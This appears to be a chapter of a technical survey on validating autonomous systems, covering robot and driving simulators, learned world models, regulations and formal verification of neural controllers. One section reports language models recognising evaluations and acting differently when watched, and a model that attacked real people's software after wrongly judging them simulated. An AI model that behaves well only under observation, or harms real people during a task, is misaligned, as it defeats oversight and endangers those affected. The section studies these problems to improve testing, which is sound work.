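When failures are very rare, there are too few real ones to reliably compare simulated and real failure rates, or to combine simulated and real runs statistically. Recreating known failures in the simulator is more practical. But a simulator that reproduces all of 20 real failures could still miss about 14% of such failures, because a simulator with that miss rate would reproduce all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). The 20 cases also include only kinds of failure that somebody has already seen.

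### Robot arms in SIMPLER

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, the simulator described in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, mainly to choose between policies. In SIMPLER, a robot arm picks up a drink can, moves one object near another, or opens and closes drawers. The policies had learned from real-robot data, and Li and colleagues had also tested them on real robots.

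To score the simulator's ranking, they proposed a metric that penalises a wrong order according to how much it matters. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and let $V_{ij}$ equal $|R_i - R_j|$ if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The mean maximum rank violation over $N$ policies is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} V_{ij}.$$

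Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 20% of the time on the real system. A simulator that ranks the first two in the wrong order gets a score of $(0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3 \approx 0.03$, and one that ranks the last two in the wrong order gets $(0 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 \approx 0.37$. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, although only the second mistake would matter much to a developer.

Li and colleagues compared two versions of the simulator with an open-loop score, the error in predicting actions on recorded demonstrations. The middle columns give correlations with real success:

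| Method | Can | Move near | Drawer | Average | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded actions | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| Simulation, randomised appearance | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| Simulation, matched appearance | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.056 |

The matched version uses a photograph of the real room as the background and takes the colours and textures of the objects and the arm from real images. Li and colleagues also adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until recorded actions moved it along nearly the same path as the real arm. Nearly all the advantage of matched over randomised appearance comes from the drawer task.

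These correlations come from only six policies, three of which are versions of RT-1 saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. The policies vary widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank, as with the driving planners. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.924 from six policies has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.99, and one of 0.308 has an interval of about −0.67 to 0.90. Agreement across three tasks strengthens the case somewhat, as does a test on a second robot, where SIMPLER ranked three policies correctly on all but one task.

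SIMPLER is less reliable for estimating success rates than for ranking policies. In a separate comparison of three policies on the drawer task, simulated and real success rates differed by about 27 percentage points without visual matching and about 14 with full visual matching. Changing the friction and mass of objects within plausible limits moved success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. A high correlation between average success rates also does not mean that one simulated trial predicts the matching real one. In the robot-arm experiments by Badithela and colleagues, the correlation between paired trials was at most 0.72.

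The simulator predicted the effects of some changes well. Unfamiliar patterns on the table lowered success by 25% in reality and 24% in simulation, while unfamiliar plain colours lowered it by 4% and 2%. Simulation also suggested that a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm. Li and colleagues checked this by wrapping a real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance fell more than another policy's. A prediction confirmed this way is stronger evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because it could have been wrong about a condition that nobody had yet tried on a real robot.

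All of this concerns rigid objects and fixed cameras. Cloth, liquids and moving cameras would need their own comparisons.

### Learned world models as test environments

Building a simulator like SIMPLER takes manual work, especially for objects with moving parts, such as cabinets. Developers increasingly use world models instead, such as the video models compared with RoboFQE. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's action. The policy then responds to the predicted images, closing the loop without hand-written physics. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes such models as capable of high-fidelity verification before deployment.

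Several developers report that success rates in simulation closely track real ones. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, based on three policies and four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose network learned from a robot's undirected play, reports 0.88. It used 20 real trials for each policy, so a success rate near 50% in those trials has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates can fail to show which policy is better if it pools easy and hard tasks. Suppose policy A's real success rate is 90% on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, and policy B's is 80% and 10%. A world model predicts 80% and 10% for A, and 90% and 20% for B. It ranks the policies wrongly on both tasks, but the pooled correlation is 0.96 because it correctly predicts much higher success rates on the easy task than on the hard one.

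#### How world models render failures

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five policies on 20 tasks for two-armed robots in seven world models and in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator that served as the reference. They ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time to measure how much results vary by chance. They calculated correlations within each task and then averaged them.

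| Measure | Seven world models | RoboTwin, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage of a task | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 16 to 34 points | 6 points |

Even the model with the highest correlation for success (0.60) had almost no correlation (0.05) for the stage at which policies failed. In a task where a robot had to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and at placing it in 16%. A world model called DreamDojo put these figures at 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would try to improve placing when grasping failed more often.

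Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes that make a policy fail. They selected 60 pairs of similar scenes whose success rates in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 percentage points. With one policy, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

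Across all seven models and 60 pairs, 95.2% of predictions understated the size of the change. Selection explains only part of this. Random guesses would also understate most changes chosen for being large, but the second run of RoboTwin reproduced the changes almost exactly. The models also often got the direction wrong. For changes in an object's orientation, the best model predicted the direction correctly 59% of the time and the worst 26%, counting a prediction of no change as wrong.

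These tests compared world models with RoboTwin, which is itself a simulator, so they measure how well the models imitate RoboTwin rather than reality. They still weaken the case for using today's world models to find failures, because a model that can't reproduce failures in a simplified world is unlikely to reproduce those that happen in a real kitchen.

*DreamTrue* (2026) calls it "optimistic hallucination" when a world model shows a failed attempt as a success. Average absolute error does not distinguish this from ordinary noise. If a model overstates one success rate by 20 points and understates another by 20, its average absolute error is 20 points, the same as if it had overstated both by 20. *DreamTrue* therefore also measures bias, which is positive when the model tends to overstate success. The bias is zero when the two errors are in opposite directions and 20 points when both are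 overstatements.

The problem seems worst when objects touch. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that its world model's errors occur mainly while the robot is handling something, which is also when many manipulation tasks succeed or fail. Automatic judges add errors of their own. In some of *RoboWorld*'s examples, GPT-4o gave success or near-success scores to videos in which hardly anything had moved. Developers are trying to correct the bias toward success, and *ProWorld*'s training is specifically designed to preserve the results of failed actions.

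### Agents that recognise a test

A simulator for a software agent consists of invented files, web pages, users and colleagues. These may be realistic enough for the agent to carry out the task, but a capable language model can detect a suspiciously tidy inbox or an obstacle that seems deliberate. If it then acts differently, the test measures how it behaves under observation rather than in use.

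The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports UK AISI's finding that, in 96% of runs in a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

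The model may have considered that it was in a test without believing it, or believed it without acting on it, so the 96% does not show that the model behaved well only because of the test. The figure should also be compared with ordinary use. If the model considers the same possibility in most real tasks, its doing so in a test does little to distinguish the test from real use.

The figure does limit how much a good result can prove. Suppose the model had broken a rule in 1% of those runs. All the violations could have occurred in the 4% of runs without the thought, which would mean the model broke the rule in a quarter of the runs where it suspected nothing. They could also all have occurred in the other 96%. The overall rate would be the same in both cases, and 4% of a typical test is too few runs to show which is true.

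Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for a stronger effect. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator examined the model's internal activity and a judge scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, this figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour, and a developer needs both to correct a test result.

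It isn't obvious whether a simulated test will make a system look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong tendency to reason about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. As with SIMPLER, the simulated results were a better guide to which model was best than to how often any of them would misbehave.

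A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. Misbehaviour in such a test shows that the system can fail in this way, but doesn't establish how often it will.

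Removing every stated suspicion of being tested would not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it studied distinguish tests from real use in their internal activity. A better approach is to build test cases from real ones and compare the model's behaviour in both. OpenAI does this by having models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another language model imitates the tools' responses. But inconsistencies in the imitated responses can reveal the test, so each new generation of models needs a new comparison.

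### What official bodies ask for

The UN's global rules on automated driving date from 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted them as two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

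Simulation, track tests and real-world trials can each make up for weaknesses in the others, but UN News reports that the test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, and keep monitoring and reporting the vehicle's performance after it goes on sale.

The drafts relied more on these duties than on fixed tests with a pass mark, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a March 2026 session recorded by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits vehicle systems that can fail in too many ways for any fixed list of tests to cover, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the safety case. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning rather than a definitive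 validation of the technology.

Monitoring also continually checks the simulator. Suppose simulation predicts one collision per million kilometres, and the cars have three in their first 500,000. If the prediction were right, three or more would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so the manufacturer should suspect the simulator and recheck every conclusion that depends on it.

The UN rules require credible simulation, and a new standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, offers a common method for showing that a simulation is credible. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the standard assesses a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The third level matters because a simulator that works well for dry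 motorways may work poorly for snow, however carefully its makers built it. Following the standard can support an application under Regulation No. 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing military systems both in parts and as a whole. Testers break a mission and a system into pieces, test repeatedly, and combine the evidence to judge the complete system. The guidebook warns that when a component's workings are hidden, performance in untested scenarios is unknown.

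It also recommends "live, virtual, and constructive" testing. In military usage, live tests involve real people and real equipment, virtual tests put real people in simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both. Testers can mix them. Feng and colleagues did this in a civilian setting when they drove the automated car on a real track among simulated vehicles. The car's brakes and tyres were real, but a collision with a simulated vehicle could not hurt anyone.

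The guidebook covers only systems that act physically, and the ISO standard is meant for vehicles, though it could be extended to ships and aircraft. A developer who tests a coding agent in a simulated office therefore needs another method to show that the office is realistic enough.

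## Proving properties of the closed loop

Formal verification proves mathematically that every run allowed by the models of the system and its environment meets the specification. For example, it could settle whether the modelled aircraft were safe in the encounters where adaptive stress testing found no near-collision.

To state the claim exactly, let $I$ be the set of starting states, $A$ the set of unsafe states, and $\text{next}(s)$ the set of all states that the models allow one step after state $s$. This last set has more than one member if the wind, a sensor error or another driver can vary. The reachable set $R_t$ contains every state that the system can be in after $t$ steps:

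$$R_0 = I, \qquad R_{t+1} = \bigcup_{s \in R_t} \text{next}(s).$$

The system is safe for $T$ steps if $R_t$ and $A$ have no state in common for any $t$ from 0 to $T$.

Most research on verifying neural networks concerns a network alone, not the closed loop it is part of. The proofs show that every input in one set leads to an output in another, and they do not involve time or movement.

### Steering the right way off a runway

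Suppose an aircraft is taxiing along a runway whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line. The aircraft is $x$ metres off centre, and its camera system estimates the offset as $x + e$, where the error $e$ is at most 1 metre in either direction. At each step the controller removes half of the estimated offset, so the next offset is

$$x' = x - 0.5\,(x + e).$$

One property of the controller alone is that it steers towards the centre whenever the aircraft is more than 1 metre away, because the error is then too small to put the estimate on the wrong side of the centre.

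Now suppose the controller removes 2.5 times the estimated offset. It still steers towards the centre every time, so the property holds. But an aircraft that starts 5 metres to the right, with no perception error, moves to 7.5 metres left of centre and then to 11.25 metres right, which is off the runway. Only an analysis that includes the aircraft's movement can find this failure.

### Reachability analysis

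Exact reachable sets are usually intractable, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out. Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the exact one. A typical forward analysis works like this:

1. Start with a set that contains all the starting states.
2. Bound what the sensors can report from any state in the set.
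3. Bound the actions that the controller can choose in response.
4. Push the set through the dynamics with all of those actions and disturbances, and draw a simple shape, such as a box, around the result.
5. Check whether the shape touches the unsafe set. If it does not, repeat from step 2 with the new shape.

For the original runway controller, the dynamics simplify to $x' = 0.5x - 0.5e$. If the aircraft is within $B$ metres of the centre now, it will be within $0.5B + 0.5$ metres after the next step. Starting within 5 metres, the bound runs 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, or

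$$B_t = 1 + 4 \times 0.5^t.$$

It approaches 1 metre but never drops below that. The bound can't be improved, because a constant error of 1 metre can hold the aircraft 1 metre off centre. Establishing such an error bound for a real camera is a separate problem.

A reachability proof normally covers only the steps that the tool has computed. In the runway example, one computed step is enough to prove that an aircraft starting within 5 metres always stays within 5 metres. Every such aircraft is within 3 metres a step later, so the same calculation applies again. A set that the system cannot leave is called an invariant. Some methods search directly for a certificate of this kind, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that computing one is often difficult.

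Over-approximation can also make a proof fail. Suppose a tool bounds the offset and the correction separately, without tracking how the correction depends on the offset. An offset between −5 and 5 metres leads to a correction between −3 and 3 metres. Subtracting one range from the other gives a next offset of up to 8 metres, as if the aircraft could be 5 metres to the right and steer 3 metres further right.

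| Step | Correct bound | Bound without the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m | 5 m |
| 1 | 3 m | 8 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 12.5 m |

By the second step, the looser bound extends beyond the edge of the runway. The tool would then return "unknown" rather than "unsafe", because the states beyond the edge may not be reachable.

### The ACAS Xu networks by themselves

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and it issues instructions to turn rather than to climb or descend. Its original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

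Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which of the 45 networks runs.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks. Each network has 300 hidden units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The Reluplex program searches for an input that violates the property, and lets units temporarily break the on-off rule during the search.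 It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units it has repaired repeatedly. It could often eliminate all the other units after splitting on about a tenth of them.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved two of them for 42 networks, in about 8 and 3.5 hours. Both state that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. A property about distant, slower intruders took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. For another property, the program found an input on which a network's advisory differed from the lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

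The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its proofs were free of numerical error. They also did not establish whether an aircraft following the networks' advice would avoid collisions.

### The ACAS Xu loop

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Real encounters are harder, so a proof of safety under these assumptions would not be enough to certify the system. But a collision under them could not be due to noisy sensors or slow pilots.

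Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network. There are then finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its 300 units.
2. Divide all near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, into 1,267,200 cells.
3. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Keep only the rounded states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads into the cell.
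4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, which proves that the near-collision cannot happen, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the range of ACAS Xu, so it counts as a valid starting point.
5. Replay any such encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use finer rounding and search again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. The early prototype was therefore unsafe even in ideal conditions, although many of its networks had passed Reluplex's tests.

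Most of these failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran therefore tried to prove a narrower claim, that the system is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved it by checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The same claim failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and the original networks caused a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

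The proof has two limits. It applies only to the system with rounding, so an aircraft would need the rounding built in to benefit from the proof. The model checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, possibly between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

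They also compared their method with random simulation. For encounters at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million simulations found about 17 near-collisions. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million simulations found about seven near-collisions in total, all with the system's own aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less. Random testing on this scale would have suggested that faster aircraft were safe, but the backward search found the failure at 964 feet per second.

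### Why larger systems are harder

ACAS Xu suits this method because its networks are small and its encounters have few variables. If a tool divides each state variable into ten ranges, a system with two variables has 100 cells and one with 12 has a trillion. Each additional on–off unit in the controller can also double the number of patterns.

Long runs add to the difficulty, because each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation. Suppose a controller acts 50 times a second. If every step made the bound 5% too wide and these errors compounded, the bound would be about 11 times too wide after one second (50 steps) and about 39 billion times too wide after ten seconds (500 steps).

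#### Partitioning

A tool can tighten its bounds by splitting the starting set into cells and analysing each one separately. In the runway calculation that ignored the link between offset and correction, an aircraft that starts 4 to 5 metres right of centre is corrected by 1.5 to 3 metres, so its next offset is between 1 and 3.5 metres. Across all ten one-metre cells, the bound is 3.5 metres, compared with 8 without splitting. Since 3.5 is less than 5, the calculation now proves that the aircraft stays on the runway for ever, even though it still ignores the link within each cell.

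Splitting every cell equally wastes computation. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons why a tool cannot decide a cell. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, so no single verdict is correct. A loose cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but the bounds are too wide to show which. They split mixed cells along the estimated boundary between safe and unsafe states, and loose cells along the variable that most affects the controller's actions. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart using camera images, this reduced the undecided share of the starting set from 21.88% to 8.18% with the same computing budget.

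#### Working backwards

An aircraft on the runway can be more than 10 metres off centre after the next step only if it is more than 19 metres off now. One step earlier, it must have been more than 37 metres off. The states that lead to danger get further from the starting set at each step back, so no run from the starting set can take the aircraft more than 10 metres off centre.

When there are disturbances, a proof has to distinguish states that may lead to an outcome from states that must. From 20 metres off centre, the next offset is between 9.5 and 10.5 metres, so the aircraft may or may not be off the runway. From more than 21 metres, the next offset is certain to be off the runway. A safety proof has to account for every state that may lead to danger, so its backward set can include extra states but can't omit any of these. A proof that the system reaches a goal can count only states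 that must lead there, so its backward set can omit some of them but can't include any others.

Tools can also combine the two directions. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) splits a run at an intermediate step, computing forward to it from the starting states and backward to it from the unsafe ones. If the two resulting sets of states do not overlap at that step, no run of that length leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. Each calculation covers fewer steps, so less error builds up.

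#### Refining the whole run at once

Tools that push one shape at a time through the network and the dynamics are fast but lose precision. Others describe the whole run as one set of equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that could be on or off. This keeps the links between steps but becomes too slow for large networks.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, try to get both advantages by adapting a method that already works well for networks alone. Their program treats all the steps as one long calculation and encloses each curved part between linear bounds. Where the resulting bounds are too loose, it either splits the range of a state variable or fixes a unit as on or off, and it processes many of these subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor. They report a significant improvement over earlier tools but still call scale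 the central obstacle, because existing tools cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics that autonomous systems need.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

An annual friendly competition runs verification tools on the same closed-loop problems and the same hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The times below are for successful proofs by three of the tools:

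| System | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
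| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The number of state variables alone is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, but not the docking spacecraft, which has four. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty with docking to its specification, a curved speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. The pole on a cart also has only four variables, but its controller acts 500 times in ten seconds. CORA verified it only after the starting range of each variable was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

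The two obstacle-avoiding robots differ only in how their controllers were trained. Developers trained the robust controller on whole sets of possible states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. A team that plans to prove its system safe can therefore make the proof much easier by choosing a suitable training method.

A successful proof may also cover very little. The cruise control proof assumes that the car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second and the car ahead at 32 to 32.2, and it covers the next five seconds. Covering every pair of speeds up to 40 metres per second in ranges this narrow would take 40,000 proofs.

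The fourth tool, immrax, models controllers as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Because of this difference, immrax found a run in which the controller for a single pendulum violates its specification, while the other three tools proved that the controller meets it. Both results can be correct because they apply to different models of the same controller.

The tools have recently improved more in speed than in the range of problems they can solve. In 2024, they became up to ten times faster, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14, but the set of problems the tools could solve hardly changed.

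### Emergency braking with a camera

The competition's controllers receive a few numbers, such as speeds and angles, but many real controllers use cameras. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The car estimates its distance to the obstacle from 32-by-32-pixel images and adjusts its brakes 20 times a second. The proof replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images, and it holds only for the system with that network.

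The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues decided all of them for greyscale images:

| Outcome | Cells |
|---|---|
| Collision found by simulation | 3,464 |
| Proved safe by forward analysis | 2,208 |
| Proved safe after tightening or splitting | 551 |
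| Proved safe by analysing several steps together | 3 |
| Proved safe with the help of backward analysis | 3,774 |

No controller could have prevented most of the collisions. At full braking, the modelled car slows by about 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from its top speed. By the same stopping-distance formula, about 32% of the starting states lead to a collision whatever the controller does, and 35% of the cells contained a collision. The controller therefore avoids a collision from nearly every starting state where that is possible.

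This result took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, or about 43 days, for a system with only two state variables. Nearly all of that time went on the cells the earlier method had left undecided. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues had decided just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

A more accurate perception network can make the proof harder. In a separate test with colour images, the program had about ten hours with each of several perception networks. It proved 120 cells safe with a small network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, but only 10 with a larger network of a different design whose average error was 0.17 metres.

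## Proofs when the environment is hard to model

A proof about a closed loop needs a model of everything in the loop. Engineers have good equations for how a car slows down, but no equation gives the image a camera will record on a wet evening or the moment a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Seshia and colleagues put this difficulty first among five obstacles to verified AI. Formal verification had its early successes with programs such as device drivers, where the boundary between the program and its environment is clear. An environment model that allows more behaviour than is possible usually does no harm there. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

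Loose models also stop being useful in traffic. If the model lets any pedestrian jump in front of the car at any moment, the verifier will find a collision for every car that moves. If the model keeps all pedestrians on the kerb, the proof succeeds but leaves out the case that matters, in which someone steps into the road. Models of human behaviour learned from data lie in between, and their accuracy depends on the data.

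Each method below replaces the missing model with an assumption, so it matters how that assumption could be false and whether anyone would notice.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated bound on perception errors, on which a proof about the rest of the system relies. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has applied the idea to cars, drones and aircraft. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a function $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, the set $M(x)$ of readings that perception may produce. It has to meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real perception software stays within the contract,

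$$o(x,e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and condition } e \text{ under study},$$

where $o(x,e)$ is the reading in state $x$ under environmental conditions $e$, such as the light. Correctness means that the system meets its specification whichever readings from $M(x)$ it receives.

The earlier runway proof relied on such a contract, $M(x) = [x-1,\,x+1]$, and proved only that the contract was correct. That contract was tighter than necessary for staying on the runway. Even with errors of up to 10 metres, the aircraft would stay within 10 metres of the centre line, because half of 10 plus half of 10 is 10. A looser contract is easier for the camera software to meet but makes correctness harder to prove.

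Li and colleagues test conformance by sampling. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ random samples falls within the contract, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share $p$ satisfies

$$p \;\ge\; \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 15,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is one percentage point. If 99.9% of the samples conform, up to 1.1% of all images may still break the contract, and the proof does not cover any run that contains one of them. With 100 images per run, the proof could leave out about 1% of runs if the bad images are concentrated in the same runs, or 67% if they occur independently. The formula also assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling. The algorithm Li and colleagues use fits the contract to the same samples, so a careful tester would check the contract again on new samples.

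When a contract fails the correctness test over all conditions, the algorithm narrows the conditions until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Li and colleagues applied it to a prototype system that lands an aircraft from 2,300 metres out, and to a drone flying through a series of gates. It identified conditions in which each system provably meets its requirement, and others, such as a low sun, that could make the landing unsafe. Engineers can use these results to define each system's operational domain.

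A car on the road can't check a contract directly, because it doesn't know the true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore use the contract to infer all the states that could have produced each reading, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. Suppose the contract allows errors of up to 20% of the true distance and the camera software reports 30 metres. The true distance is then between 25 and 37.5 metres, so the controller acts as if it were 25.

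Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and made the corrected journeys only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the backward contract, which a neural network had learned from data, did not always contain the true state. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) used a similar method to land a quadcopter safely where a controller without it failed. Their contract contains the true value only with high probability, so the landing had no absolute guarantee either.

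### Proofs assembled from scenarios

A single contract for all weather may be too loose to be useful, but a proof that uses a separate model for each kind of weather must allow for changes during a run. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses its separate perception models to prove a bound on the failure probability that holds however conditions change from one stretch of the route to the next.

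The method is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a proof assumes what the previous part guarantees. Suppose an aircraft that enters a stretch of taxiway within 3 metres of the centre has a probability of at least 0.999 of leaving it within 3 metres, in sun, cloud or dusk. Over ten stretches, the chance of failure is then at most $10 \times 0.001 = 1\%$. This bound holds for all $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of conditions, so they don't need to be checked separately.

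The bound depends on the list of conditions and on the recorded images used to measure the error rates. The list may omit snow, and none of the individual proofs covers light that changes halfway along a stretch.

Li and colleagues describe related work by Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath that starts from the system's specification. It derives the weakest assumption about perception that would still make the system safe, without examining the perception network. A team could use this assumption as a target before training a network, but would still need to test whether the finished network meets it.

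### A learned image generator inside the proof

Another approach replaces the camera with a neural network that generates the image for any given state. The standard test case is TaxiNet, a system that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. In the version used for proofs, a small network takes an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image and estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

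Even such a small image has 128 pixel values, and most combinations of them look nothing like a runway. A proof that had to cover every combination would fail because of images no camera would ever record. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on flight simulator images. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell apart from the training images.

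In the set-up summarised by Akinwande and colleagues, the generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two latent numbers that account for differences between images taken from the same place. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network that existing tools can analyse, with four inputs instead of 128. To make the analysis easier, Katz and Corso's team trained a 232,000-parameter network to imitate the original generator, which had 2.76 million. They divided the starting states into 128 × 128 cells and proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

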